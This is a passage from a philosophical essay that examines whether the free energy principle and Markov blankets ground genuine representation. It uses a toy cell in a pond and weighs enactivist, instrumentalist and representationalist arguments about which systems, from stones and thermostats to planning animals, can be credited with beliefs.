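Ramstead and colleagues suggest looking at free energy itself. They argue that free energy compares the sensory data with what the system expects under some hypothesis, so a high value indicates that the hypothesis explains the data badly. In the toy model, however, free energy is higher in a case where q matches the posterior exactly (about 9.5, with the tension at 4 and the interior at −2) than in one where q differs from it (about 5.5, with the tension at 2 and the interior at 0). The matching case has the higher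 value only because such a high tension is rare.

They also say that high free energy may mean that another hypothesis would do better. This suggests a more useful measure, the free energy minus the lowest free energy possible at the present tension. This difference is 2 in the first case and zero in the second, as one would want. But it is zero for the average interior at every tension, so we still have to ask whether fluctuations are errors.

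#### A cell in the wrong pond

A clearer case of error arises if someone moves the cell to a pond containing a chemical that tightens the membrane and is most concentrated when the water is salty. High tension now goes with salty water, and at a tension of 2 the average saltiness is 1 instead of −1. The interior responds to the membrane as before and settles around −1. If the interior ever stood for the saltiness of a pond, it should now be wrong, and a pore it controls would stay open just when the cell needs it closed.

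The theory does not give this result. Once the cell and the new pond have a steady state, σ has to be recalculated from their joint density, which gives σ(μ) = −μ. An interior of −1 now encodes a pond at 1. The belief is correct again, although nothing inside the cell has changed and the pore still opens and closes at the wrong times. A theorist could avoid this by assigning some other q, since the equations of motion are compatible with beliefs that are off by a constant. But then the theorist would have chosen the mistake, and a cell with the mistaken belief would be physically identical to one with the correct belief.

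If the old pond fixes what the interior means, the case comes out as expected. An interior of −1 still encodes a pond at −1, and its divergence from the new posterior is 4 whenever the tension is 2. This would be a systematic error, and the pore's faulty behavior would be a symptom of it. Biological function, which Ruth Millikan appeals to in her theory of content, can justify using the old pond. If the pore evolved because it closed in salty water, the states that close it are supposed to occur in salty water, even when they do not.

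Ramstead and colleagues have some sympathy with this, since they say that organisms acquire content through histories of interaction with their surroundings. But appealing to history adds a premise to the argument from Markov blankets. Two cells could have the same membrane, interior and steady state with the same pond, while only one had ancestors in a pond where high tension accompanied fresh water. σ would be the same for both cells, but if history fixes content, one is mistaken about its pond and the other may not be.

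## Why enactivists deny that synchrony is representation

Enactivists deny that a cell's interior has to represent anything, at least in basic forms of cognition. They explain the cell's success by how well its activity suits the pond it lives in, without supposing that anything inside the cell represents the pond.

Some enactivists accept the mathematics of the free energy principle and reject only the claim that internal states represent the outside world. Others argue that the mathematics leaves out what makes a system alive, so no interpretation of it could yield a theory of living minds.

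### Attunement instead of description

Bruineberg and colleagues argued from Huygens' clocks that the inferential description is unnecessary, and they also propose a replacement for it. They read free energy as a measure of how poorly an organism and its surroundings are attuned. An organism is well attuned if its body and skills suit its niche and its dealings with the niche tend towards a stable balance. On this account, internal states prepare an animal to act on what its situation offers. For example, a hungry person is drawn to eat an apple, and a cold person to wrap up in a blanket.

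The enactivists' opponents follow Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century scientist who regarded perception as unconscious inference. On this view, the brain tests hypotheses about the hidden causes of its sensations, much as a scientist would. Hohwy defends a modern version and concludes that the mind is "inferentially secluded" from the world.

The argument against Hohwy starts from the two parts of free energy, which are the divergence and the improbability of the organism's sensory states. An organism can reduce the divergence by revising its beliefs, but it can change how improbable its sensory states are only by acting. A person with a temperature of 39.8 °C would not survive for long by coming to expect that temperature. She has to act, for example by going to the doctor. Someone falling down the stairs might likewise predict the fall perfectly, but she needs to regain her balance.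 Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that if the brain is a scientist, it is a crooked one that has decided in advance that it is alive and manipulates the experiment until the evidence fits.

Their premise about action is true of the surprisal of sensory states, but not of the surprisal in the repaired lemma, which also covers the interior. If the toy cell's tension is 2 and its interior moves from 0 to −1, that surprisal falls by 1 without any action. Free energy does not measure attunement alone either, because a rare state of the membrane also raises it. The divergence is closer to what Bruineberg and colleagues have in mind.

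A representationalist can accept that perception serves action and still hold that it has content, just as a tide table exists to guide action and can still be wrong. Bruineberg and colleagues imagine someone sinking to the bottom of the sea with a weight tied to her feet, who could cut the rope with the knife in her pocket. She can do this only if the knife is there. They allow that the state of the environment may matter for some kinds of action, but insist that it isn't the organism's central question. That makes accuracy a means to successful action, which is compatible with representation.

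Enactivists have a better argument, which is that representational content is unnecessary if the coupling between a bacterium and its surroundings already explains why its behaviour suits those surroundings. They therefore doubt that the particles in Friston's simulation have representational states. But this argument applies only while the coupling lasts.

### Planning without contact

The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Andy Clark have both objected that an animal that deals with absent or future things seems to need internal structures that stand in for them. A person planning tomorrow's journey, for example, has no contact with tomorrow's trains.

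Bruineberg and colleagues answer that planning and imagining may reuse skills people acquired in direct dealings with the world, and that people also arrange their surroundings to support their thinking, as architects do at work. They treat how much each contributes as an empirical question, and they leave open whether explaining an organism's inner structure ever requires representations.

Van Es (2021) gives a bolder answer in *Tools for Thought*, a doctoral thesis that defends the free energy principle as a tool for enactivists. He discusses the embedded view, a theory of vision that explains much of cognition without representations but still uses them to explain activities involving absent things. Van Es argues that the mechanism that explains the other activities can explain these too.

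Appealing to the surroundings does not eliminate representations. An architect's sketch represents a building that doesn't exist yet, so this answer only moves the representation from the head to the paper. It also doesn't explain how someone can plan a route with her eyes closed.

The appeal to reused skills is more promising, but a skill that runs without contact with the thing it concerns may itself be a representation. Before a voyage, a navigator sets a chronometer to the time at the home port. At sea nothing connects it to the port, and its own springs and wheels keep it matching the port's time. None of these parts describes anything, but the navigator uses the reading in place of the time at the port, so an error of one minute puts the ship's calculated longitude off by a quarter of a degree. If one part of a brain uses another part's activity in this way, calling that activity a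 skill doesn't show that it lacks content.

### The enacted generative model

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) argue in *A tale of two densities* that representationalists have looked for content in the wrong probability distribution. Gładziejewski and others identify the brain's map of the world with its generative model. Ramstead and colleagues distinguish that model from the variational density q, which they call the recognition density.

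Ramstead and colleagues argue that a map-like representation needs a physical structure to carry it. Internal states encode the centre and width of the recognition density, q, and those states change as evidence arrives. But no internal state encodes the generative model, which consists of relations among the quantities that change. The model exists only in the organism's dynamics, including its adaptive behaviour. They therefore write that the organism embodies the recognition density and enacts the generative model.

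The toy cell's interior encodes a belief about the pond. The generative model links high tension with fresh water, but no concentration or tension in the cell encodes this rule. The rule is visible only in how the system changes, since the interior becomes more dilute when the tension rises, as the pond does on average.

Ramstead and colleagues compare the generative model to a control system. The model contains expectations about what ought to happen to a creature of a certain kind, and the creature acts to make them come true. They add that the model usually has more structure than the external processes it concerns. Nothing in the world corresponds to the coordinated movement of a person's hands until she moves them, so the model cannot have copied that movement from the world.

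This argument is weakest for creatures that learn. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues treated synaptic strengths in their experiment as beliefs about how the hidden sources drove the electrodes, and such rules belong to the generative model. A defender could reply that the synapses encode another recognition density, one over the model's parameters. But then a physical structure in the dish would still resemble the causal pattern outside it, which is most of what Gładziejewski argues for, even if that structure is called a recognition density instead of a generative model.

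Ramstead and colleagues' claims about the generative model are also in tension. They hold that it never exists outside the dynamics, but that organisms use it to select their actions. The law of gravitation describes how a planet moves, but the planet does not use the law to choose its path. If the generative model is a consequence of behaviour in the same sense, it can't also guide that behaviour. If something in the organism does guide behaviour using the model's expectations, one can ask where it is and whether it represents anything.

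### The scientist's model and the organism's

According to Van Es, such tensions arise because writers on the free energy principle use "model" both for something a scientist draws up to study a system and for something the system itself uses. The scientist's model lists the system's variables and their statistical relations. As long as the system persists, its variables stay within certain bounds, which in the scientist's model amounts to free energy staying low. Some writers conclude that the system uses the model to keep its free energy low. Van Es objects that this conclusion needs a further argument, which they don't supply.

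*Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) uses an egg-and-spoon race only to explain the formalism, but the example also illustrates the gap between synchrony and representation. One can treat the egg as the internal states, the influences that reach it through the spoon as the sensory states, and the runner as the external states. While the egg stays on the spoon, those influences stay within a narrow range. Anyone who knows what the egg can withstand can work out a probability distribution over what the runner might be doing. Because the runner does all the balancing, this distribution is useful to a scientist but not to the egg.

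In a joint chapter, van Es and Inês Hipólito sort interpretations of the principle by whether the model represents its target and whether it is a real part of the world or only a scientific tool. They conclude that only instrumentalism, the view that the model is only a scientific tool, is tenable. Whether the model represents anything then becomes a general question about how scientific models work, which cognitive scientists can leave to philosophers of science.

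Van Es also argues that the representational reading contradicts itself when blankets lie within blankets. If a neuron has its own Markov blanket inside the brain's larger one, then as a system in its own right it must represent its neighbours, because they lie outside its blanket. But it need not represent them when considered as part of the brain, because they belong to the same system. A representationalist can avoid the contradiction by saying that a state represents something only relative to a boundary. The serious drawback is that the content then depends on which boundary the theorist picks, as it did for the cell with a two-layered membrane.

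Gomez-Marin's *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer* makes a broader version of the complaint. It warns that metaphors turned into mathematical models can end up as metaphysics, and that a theory meant to explain everything in principle may explain nothing in practice. The warning about the free energy principle's scope is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular system lacks a model.

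#### Kirchhoff and Friston on "as if"

Michael Kirchhoff has worked on both sides of this question, co-authoring papers with both van Es and Friston. In a 2025 paper with Julian Kiverstein and Ian Robertson, he accused several philosophers of a "literalist fallacy", which Kirchhoff (2025) describes in *The Idealized Mind* as the mistake of inferring instrumentalism from a theory's use of idealizations. Physicists idealize constantly, yet many philosophers still think that physics aims at truth.

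The charge is correct, but it does not address the argument about the two uses of "model". That argument does not depend on whether the scientist's model is idealized, because even a perfectly accurate model of the egg would not be one that the egg uses.

Kirchhoff's realism gives representationalists little support either. *Intro to Michael Kirchhoff’s: The Idealized Mind* compares mental representation to an ideal gas, which is useful to scientists but doesn't exist. In his view, brains do not literally compute or process information. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Kirchhoff's introduction, objects that the comparison fails because physicists who imagine a frictionless plane know which measurable quantity they are setting to zero, while nobody has specified which quantity the notion of representation simplifies. The objection is a good one, since real gases approach the ideal as their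 density falls, and Kirchhoff needs to explain what brains approach.

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a commentary on Kirchhoff's book, Friston defends his frequent use of the phrase "as if", which he says marks a mathematical equivalence, not an approximation. An astronomer can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity, though someone landing there needs to know about its craters. Friston claims that one can likewise describe neural activity exactly by treating it as inference under a generative model, at a suitable scale such as that of large populations of neurons.

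In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff accepts that such a description can be exact, but only in an idealized setting. He compares it to Galileo's law that a ball released on one side of a U-shaped cavity will reach the same height on the other. The law holds in a model without friction or air resistance, but no real ball obeys it perfectly. Kirchhoff does not think this discredits Friston.

How exactly a description fits a process matters less than what we can conclude from it. Within geometrical optics, light passing from air into water takes exactly the quickest path, but nobody concludes that the light compares routes. An equivalence between a physical process and an inference is also symmetric, so it gives as much reason to redescribe the inference as physics as the reverse.

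Friston has a better reply to instrumentalists in the same commentary, where he remarks that scientific models, including the free energy principle, are parts of somebody's generative model. This raises a difficulty even if one doesn't fully accept it, because calling the model a tool for scientists assumes that scientists can use one thing to represent another. Enactivists must eventually explain how scientists do this, and leaving the question to philosophers of science only postpones it. But Friston's reply shows at most that some organisms have models, and gives no reason to think that an egg or a bacterium does.

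### What is left to deny

Enactivists who keep the mathematics usually accept that internal states parametrize a distribution over external states, so it is unclear what they deny when they say that these states do not represent. In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead and colleagues even grant that internal states encode "exploitable structural similarities" with the environment, which help to control action, and that structural representationalists are right about this. But they deny that the generative model is the representation.

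The later views of the people involved show that the mathematics does little to settle the question. A year after that paper, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito argued that the formalism already contains a semantics. By 2021, Hipólito was defending instrumentalism alongside van Es.

If "parametrize" means only that σ and a rule for the width assign a distribution to each internal state, an enactivist can easily deny that the states represent anything, because the idle dye in the toy cell has such a distribution too. But because nothing in this definition requires the organism to use the similarity, she can no longer call it exploitable, and her position becomes van Es's instrumentalism.

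Suppose an enactivist grants that the organism does use the similarity, and that its actions succeed because of the match. She then accepts two of the main conditions that Gładziejewski and others place on structural representation. She can still resist their conclusion by comparing the organism to a key. The ridges of a key match the pins of a lock, and the match explains why the key turns. If the key is bent, it fails to work, but it is not mistaken about the lock. Similarly, she can say that the cell in the pond where the meaning of high tension has reversed is badly adapted to the new pond but has no false belief about it. On this version of the argument, she denies that the match brings a standard of accuracy beyond the difference between working and failing.

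That position is coherent for a bacterium but harder to maintain for the organisms that Ramstead and colleagues describe. A structural representation, unlike a key, should also work offline and let its user detect errors. Ramstead and colleagues write that some organisms select courses of action by their expected free energy, which means evaluating outcomes that have not occurred. They add that this lets an organism test its beliefs, because expected free energy tracks the difference between those beliefs and how things turn out. If an organism really does this, its states work offline and it can detect errors in them.

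Van Es and Erik Myin try to avoid this conclusion by challenging the four conditions for representation. They present a case that meets all four but that few people would intuitively call a representation. If the case succeeds, representationalists need a stricter definition, but animals that plan might still have representations under it. So keeping the mathematics while rejecting content is tenable for simple creatures. For creatures that plan, defenders of this position must either treat the planning model as a scientist's tool or explain how the model's beliefs differ from representations in more than name.

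### What a steady state leaves out of life

Other enactivists question whether a steady state and a Markov blanket can describe a living thing, which both sides of this dispute assume. They build on the idea that life and mind share the same basic organization, which Bruineberg and colleagues associate with Hans Jonas, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson. Its biological core is autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept that Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing its own components and thereby keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. For example, a cell's chemistry produces the membrane that holds that chemistry together.

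Later enactivists generalize this into a definition of autonomy. Every process in an autonomous system depends on at least one other process in it and supports at least one other, a property they call operational closure. The system is also precarious, because its processes would run down without this mutual support. An organism's surroundings therefore matter to it. Sugar, for example, matters to a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to survive. Enactivists use the term *sense-making* for responding to things according to what they mean for one's survival.

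#### Boundaries and pebbles

Defenders of the free energy principle have proposed that Markov blankets capture operational closure in statistical terms. Critics reply that the two properties differ in kind, because closure concerns how processes sustain one another, while a blanket concerns conditional independence among variables. Ionizing radiation, for example, can pass through a cell's membrane and damage the molecules inside without first changing the membrane. The membrane's state then no longer screens off the inside from the outside, but the cell may repair the damage and remain operationally closed. A defender can restore the independence by counting the molecules the radiation hits as sensory states, but the statistical boundary would then run through the cell's interior and would no longer be the boundary that the cell produces.

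A system can also have a blanket without producing anything. Van Es and Kirchhoff call this the pebble challenge, because the formalism seems to apply to a pebble as readily as to an organism. Friston and Klaas Stephan anticipated the problem in 2007 and answered that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings and stays far from equilibrium, whereas a stone is largely at equilibrium. This separates plants from stones but does not capture self-production, since a convection cell in a heated fluid is also far from equilibrium but makes none of its own parts.

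Van Es and Kirchhoff propose to meet the challenge by building the enactive notion of autonomy into the free energy principle. Van Es reports that the formalism can accommodate an organism's capacity to distinguish itself from its environment but cannot accommodate precariousness. He takes this as a reason to use the principle within an enactive theory rather than as a replacement for one.

#### Precariousness

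The toy model shows why precariousness is hard to include. At normal tension, an interior that is one unit too salty becomes fresher at a rate of 2, and one that is 20 units too salty does so at a rate of 40. The further the model cell strays, the faster it recovers, whereas a real cell would die at some point.

Adding death to the model removes the steady state that the theory needs. If a cell that cannot divide has a 1% chance of dying each day, fewer than 3% of such cells survive a year, and the only stable distribution is one in which every cell is dead. A defender can instead use the distribution of states among the cells that are still alive, which may settle down long before they die out. This is a reasonable approximation when death is rare, but the theorist has to specify in advance what counts as being alive, which is what enactivists want a theory of life to explain.

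The same difficulty affects the attempt to derive what matters to an organism from surprisal. Bruineberg and colleagues say that surprisal is relative to an animal that cares about its situation, and they define a version of it in terms of the conditions in which the animal can live. If probabilities are instead long-run frequencies, as in Friston's proof, a cell that spends its whole life in a polluted pond has low surprisal there, even while the pollution is slowly killing it. So what matters to the organism comes from the biology of survival, which the probabilities do not contain.

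#### History

Living things also change in ways that depend on their past, and critics argue that a fixed density cannot describe this. For example, the version of the cell whose interior has no effect on its membrane might survive a salt shock and then build extra pumps, so that its average interior responds half as strongly to the tension, −b/4 instead of −b/2. This changes σ(μ) from μ to 2μ. A theorist who pools data from equal periods before and after the shock gets σ(μ) = 4μ/3, which is wrong for both periods.

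Van Es and Kirchhoff acknowledge that organisms are not strictly in steady states. They treat the density as an approximation that holds over a chosen period, such as a day for a bodily rhythm. The approximation works well when an organism changes slowly compared with the rhythm. In the example, this would mean using one map before the shock and another after it. But the two maps don't describe how the cell changed in between, which is the part of its history that enactivists consider essential.

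A defender could instead treat the number of pumps as another internal variable. If shocks recur and the cell loses its extra pumps between them, the enlarged system can have a steady state, and its present state carries a trace of its past. Critics are therefore wrong if they claim that no system in a steady state can depend on its history. But the remedy fails for changes that happen only once. An animal is an embryo briefly and only once, so we can't learn how it develops from the long-run share of time it spends at that stage. One could take frequencies across many animals of the same species, but the expectations would then belong to the species, and an individual with an unusual history would count as improbable even if it was thriving.

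These objections give good reason to doubt that a steady-state density captures what is distinctive about life. They do not show that living things lack representations, because organisms might still have content under a theory that included precariousness and history. Sense-making itself may require content. If a bacterium swims towards a poison because the poison affects its receptors as sugar does, it is natural to say that the bacterium has mistaken the poison for food. Radical enactivists such as Hutto and Myin, who reject content in basic minds altogether, criticize the notion of sense-making for this reason.

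## Which systems should be credited with beliefs

A stone on the bank of the pond also has a boundary, its surface, through which the air warms or cools its interior. Suppose that when the surface is 4 °C above normal, the interior averages 2 °C above normal and the air 5 °C, and that these proportions hold at every surface temperature. Suppose also that the interior and air temperatures are independent given the surface temperature. The stone then has a Markov blanket and a synchronization map, σ(μ) = 2.5μ. Once a theorist chooses a width, each interior temperature corresponds to a probability distribution over air temperatures. If a blanket and a map are enough for belief, the stone has beliefs about the air temperature.

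Most people would conclude that a blanket and a map are not enough. A defender of the free energy principle can reply that the stone does have beliefs, in a sense of the word too weak to be surprising. Alternatively, she can credit a system with beliefs only where doing so helps to predict it, or add conditions that the stone fails to meet. (Some critics argue that Markov blankets exist only in scientists' models, in which case even the list of candidates depends on the choice of model.)

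### Accepting the stone

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, accept that Bayesian mechanics applies to stones, at least over a suitable period. They use "belief" and "probability density" interchangeably, and set aside the ordinary sense in which a belief can be true or false. On their account, the theory fails only for objects with no structure or no environment. They hold that it cannot be used to distinguish living from non-living systems, or conscious from non-conscious ones, and they regard this as an advantage.

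A line between systems with and without beliefs could rest on physical organization. Some argue that any principled line between cognitive and non-cognitive systems would imply a kind of life force, as if learning and perception obeyed different laws from those that govern a stone. But systems that obey the same laws can still differ in what they do. A stomach digests food and a stone does not, although both obey the same chemistry, because of how the stomach's parts work together.

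The weak sense of "belief" answers the objection, since anyone can agree that a stone's temperature corresponds to a distribution over air temperatures. But in that sense, saying that the stone infers the weather means only that its temperature varies with the weather, and the same holds for the cell and its pond. Ramstead and colleagues seem to want more. They describe the principle as a scientific map of a part of the world that itself behaves like a map, and they say that this supports a stronger, representational reading. Defining belief as a probability density does not support that reading.

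They also claim that, unless someone breaks the blanket, a system that performs approximate Bayesian inference does not differ meaningfully from one that only looks as if it does. This is too strong. Suppose one device keeps a count of salty and fresh readings, while another plays back a recording of the first device's outputs. The two behave identically as long as the readings repeat, but a new sequence of readings would expose the recording without anyone opening either device.

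Someone who credits every system with a Markov blanket with beliefs can still restrict other properties, such as consciousness, to some of those systems. Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues look for further structure that a conscious system must have. They start from the nested blankets in the brain and pick out those that help to select actions.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) treat sentience as a matter of degree in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*. They use the word for behaviour that rests on inference, and credit a thermostat with only a weak form of it because the thermostat has a single variable for representing and acting on its surroundings. They add that a system needs more internal states than there are external states that matter to it. But the number of variables is a poor measure of sentience. A physicist could record the temperature at a million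 points inside a stone, which would then have a million internal variables and still only conduct heat.

### Belief as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats belief as part of a strategy for predicting behaviour, which he calls the intentional stance. An observer assumes that a system has the beliefs and goals that suit its situation, works out what the system would rationally do, and expects it to do that. The strategy works well for people but is useless for the lectern that Friston, Wiese and Hobson mention, because an observer has to know already that lecterns stay where they are.

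Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, regard it as an open question whether the free energy principle is a heuristic of this kind or a claim about what organisms really do. They point out that a system may behave in a way that minimizes free energy without carrying out any such computation.

If the principle is a predictive strategy, we should use it to credit a system with beliefs only where the inferential description predicts more than the plain dynamics, or predicts the same from less information. The toy cell fails this test. Deriving the motion of its interior from free energy requires σ, a width for q and a correction to the speed, and the result is an equation that the plain dynamics gives directly.

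Now consider a cell that takes repeated readings of a pond that is either salty or fresh and never changes. It closes a pore once salty readings outnumber fresh ones by two. If its sensor is right 80% of the time and both kinds of pond are equally common, the cell acts when the probability of salt reaches 0.94. A biologist could describe this behaviour by the rule "close at a lead of two", without mentioning beliefs. An observer who takes the intentional stance might suppose instead that the cell closes the pore when it is more than 90% confident. The two descriptions agree about this sensor but differ about others:

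| Reliability of the sensor | Change in the odds per salty reading | Lead needed for more than 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | × 19 | 1 |
| 80% | × 4 | 2 |
| 70% | × 2.3 | 3 |
| 60% | × 1.5 | 6 |

A simple counter would still close the pore at a lead of two after its sensor had deteriorated. A more elaborate cell could detect the change from how often successive readings agree, which is 68% of the time for the 80% sensor and 52% for the 60% sensor. If this cell then waited for a lead of six, an observer could have predicted the change from the inferential description but not from the simple rule. A complete account of the cell's chemistry would also allow the prediction, but it would be far longer and would not apply to another species that did the same thing with different molecules. Dennett holds that such patterns are real, even though an observer has to adopt the stance to see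 them.

The observer has to fix the attributed beliefs before the test, because almost any behaviour is rational given suitable beliefs. According to Friston and colleagues, the complete class theorem in statistics states that, for any behaviour and any preferences, some prior beliefs make the behaviour optimal. If a cell's pore is stuck shut, for example, a theorist can describe the cell as certain that the pond is salty, so that no reading should change that belief and keeping the pore closed is always best. If the observer fixes the beliefs in advance, however, a prediction such as the lead of six can fail even while the blanket stays intact.

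By this standard, the cultured neurons of Isomura and colleagues are better candidates for having beliefs than the Watt governor, because the Bayesian description of the cultures led to new predictions. Dennett also had an independent reason for the standard, since he wanted to explain why talk of beliefs works so well for people. Its weakness is that a description's usefulness depends on what else the observer knows. If a biologist discovers a short chemical rule that predicts the elaborate cell just as well, the inferential description loses its advantage, although nothing about the cell has changed. A defender can avoid this by comparing the inferential description with the best possible alternative, even if no one has found it. Whether a system has beliefs would then not depend on what the observer knows, but it would be much harder to establish.

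### Strange particles

Some defenders add conditions to the physics itself. Da Costa presents the division of the boundary into sensory and active parts as one step towards a theory more specific to biological systems. However, a thermostat also has these parts, in its sensor and its heater.

Friston and colleagues go further and sort "particles", their term for the inside of a system together with its blanket. Inert particles have no active states. Conservative particles are large enough for the random fluctuations of their own states to be negligible. A *strange* particle is a conservative one whose active states do not directly influence its internal states. Its internal states therefore move according to

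dμ/dt = f(s, μ)

in which a does not appear. The inside of such a system can register its own actions only through their effects on its senses. Its variational density therefore covers its actions as well as the outside world:

q(η, a) = p(η, a | s)

Here the letters stand for whole paths, and the equation requires that different sensory paths lead to different internal paths.

Friston and colleagues illustrate the result with a fish. To an observer, the fish seems to hunt for food. From the fish's point of view, they say, the water happens to carry it in ways that bring food to its mouth. The fish has beliefs about its movements but does not know that it causes them. They suggest that strange particles may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour.

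The condition excludes the stone, which has no active states, and the toy cell, whose interior is too noisy, but it admits the thermostat. The heater warms the room, the room warms the sensor, and the sensor changes the control signal. The heater has no direct effect on that signal. If the signal follows the sensor smoothly and without noise, each history of readings produces a different history of the signal, so the thermostat meets the condition as the fish does.

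Suppose an engineer adds a wire that carries a current from the heater back to the controller. The controller now has better information about the heater, but the thermostat is no longer strange, because an active state influences an internal one. A theorist can make it strange again by listing the current in the wire as a sensory state. The device is the same under both descriptions, so strangeness is a doubtful criterion for having beliefs. The criterion does have an independent motive, since it comes from a general classification of how states can influence one another, and Friston and colleagues see a parallel in the signals by which the brain keeps track of its own motor commands. But there is no particular reason to expect a classification made for that purpose to distinguish systems that have beliefs from those, like thermostats, that don't.

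### Beliefs about beliefs

The fish lacks a belief about the connection between its internal states and its movements. To supply one, Da Costa and Sandved-Smith introduced metacognitive particles in *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles* (2024). They developed the idea in a longer paper, *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024), which begins by separating having a blanket from having beliefs. Earlier accounts had joined the two by definition. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call a particle cognitive only if its most likely internal path, given the path of its blanket, encodes the posterior for the outside. This condition applies the existence condition for σ to paths. It would exclude the cell with a two-layered membrane, if the cell's paths behave as its states do, but not necessarily the stone.

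In a metacognitive particle, one part of the inside, μ⁽²⁾, encodes a distribution over another part, μ⁽¹⁾, which in turn encodes a distribution over the outside. A bell curve is fully specified by its centre and width, so a distribution over those two numbers is a belief about a belief. In passive metacognition, μ⁽²⁾ has to infer μ⁽¹⁾ through the blanket they share. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa give the example of someone who is surprised that she can no longer taste coffee and might then examine herself and act accordingly. In active metacognition, μ⁽²⁾ has its own blanket inside the system and acts on μ⁽¹⁾, for instance by changing the precision of the beliefs that μ⁽¹⁾ encodes. They compare this change in precision to attention.

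Simple devices seem able to meet this condition too. The air temperature in an unheated house varies with the weather, so on this theory it can encode a belief about the weather. A refrigerator's control signal varies with the air temperature in the kitchen, and the heat from its compressor warms that air. If the necessary blankets and maps exist, the theory implies that a house with a refrigerator has beliefs about its own beliefs and can change them.

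Sandved-Smith and Da Costa identify the sense of agency with a joint distribution over lower-level internal states and actions, and measure its strength by the mutual information between them:

KL[q(μ⁽¹⁾, a) ‖ q(μ⁽¹⁾) q(a)]

The measure is zero if the higher level treats internal states and actions as unrelated, but it also shrinks as the higher level becomes more certain about μ⁽¹⁾. Suppose the action is normally distributed around μ⁽¹⁾ with a variance of 0.5. If the higher level's uncertainty about μ⁽¹⁾ also has a variance of 0.5, the measure is 0.35 nats. If that uncertainty falls to a variance of 0.05, the measure falls to 0.05 nats, and with no uncertainty it is zero. Since the parts of a strange particle have no random fluctuations, its higher level may well be able to infer the lower level exactly, and its sense of agency would then vanish. Mutual information is also symmetric, so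 it cannot distinguish a belief that internal states cause actions from a belief that actions cause internal states.

A defender could fix the first problem by measuring agency before the higher level has received its evidence. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa offer a way to test the measure, predicting that it will correlate with behaviour in an experiment where participants try to discover which of several moving squares they control. They leave the exact conditions under which metacognitive beliefs exist to later work.

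The motive for this condition doesn't depend on the stone, because the condition is meant to describe introspection and the experience of acting. For the same reason, it isn't a plausible requirement for belief in general. A young child can believe that there is milk in the cup without any beliefs about that belief. Requiring every belief to be the object of another belief would also lead to a regress. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa conjecture that every system has an innermost "cognitive core" that encodes beliefs but is not itself the object of any. Under this requirement, the core would have no beliefs, so the next level out would have none either, and so on to the outermost level.

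### Comparing courses of action

Corcoran and colleagues propose that cognition requires the ability to detach from the present and consider what would happen under other circumstances. They start from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that cognition evolved to coordinate behaviour with complex surroundings. On a broad reading of this idea, even bacteria are cognitive agents, because they adjust to their surroundings. Corcoran and colleagues think that reading blurs important differences in how organisms deal with uncertainty.

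Some organisms correct a disturbance after it happens (homeostasis), while others prepare for it (allostasis). An animal whose temperature begins to rise before dawn is anticipating the day, but a fixed daily rhythm can produce this rise without the animal comparing any alternatives. Corcoran and colleagues hold that neither kind of regulation is enough to make a system cognitive. In their view, a cognitive system must have a model of its surroundings that it can use to explore situations other than the actual one.

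Two simulations by Friston and colleagues show what comparing courses of action adds to strangeness. In one, an agent writes by hand. Its designers built in the expectation that six points will attract its finger one after another, and its arm moves to fulfil the resulting predictions. The other simulation has the agent that inspects a picture of a face and calculates where to look next. Both illustrate the equations for strange particles, but only the second agent compares courses of action.

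One can test an animal for this ability. Suppose a bird flies to the left of two feeders every morning because that one usually holds more food. One evening, it sees someone empty the left feeder. A bird with nothing but a habit would still go left the next morning. If it flies straight to the right feeder, it has avoided arriving at an empty feeder, an outcome it never experienced. This is good evidence that something in the bird stood in for that outcome. σ could not have identified this internal state, because σ pairs average internal states with the external states that occur alongside them, and the bird's arrival at the empty feeder never occurs.

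This condition excludes the stone, the thermostat, the house and probably most bacteria. It includes animals that plan and seems to include the simulated eye-movement agent. The question of what cognition is for gives an independent reason to adopt the condition, although Corcoran and colleagues openly want a narrower boundary than adaptive flexibility provides. A critic could draw the line at allostasis instead, which would include plants and many microorganisms.

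Requiring a system to compare courses of action may be too strict a test for belief. A frog that snaps at a pellet seems to have mistaken it for a fly, and it could do so without ever comparing two courses of action. However, Corcoran and colleagues are defining cognition rather than belief, and they could allow that simpler creatures have states that are accurate or inaccurate in a more limited way.

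### Self-maintenance

Enactivists would credit beliefs only to systems that have to maintain themselves. That would include bacteria, plants and animals but exclude the stone, the thermostat and the governor, none of which produces or repairs its own parts. A candle flame is a harder case, because its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it. Friston denies that a flame has a Markov blanket, so a theory that required both a blanket and self-maintenance would exclude it.

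The condition has a strong independent rationale. If a system can perish, some outcomes are better for it than others, so it can succeed or fail regardless of an observer's purposes. But a system can have something at stake without having a belief. The cell with the salt pump and the cell with the pore both maintain themselves, so self-maintenance doesn't distinguish them. Only the cell with the pore relies on its interior to stand in for the pond, and so only that cell has a state that looks at all like a belief.

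The self-maintenance condition also has trouble accounting for error. If a state stands for whatever makes its effects useful to the system's survival now, then in the pond where high tension goes with salty water, the cell's pore no longer helps it, so the cell cannot be mistaken. A theorist can count the cell as mistaken only by adding its history to the condition.

A believer may also not need to maintain itself. A patient whose heart and lungs have stopped working keeps her beliefs while a machine circulates and oxygenates her blood. An enactivist can answer that the rest of her body is still producing and repairing its tissues, and that every organism depends on outside help. That reply is fair, but it makes self-maintenance a matter of degree, and her beliefs do not seem to weaken as machines take over more of her body's functions.

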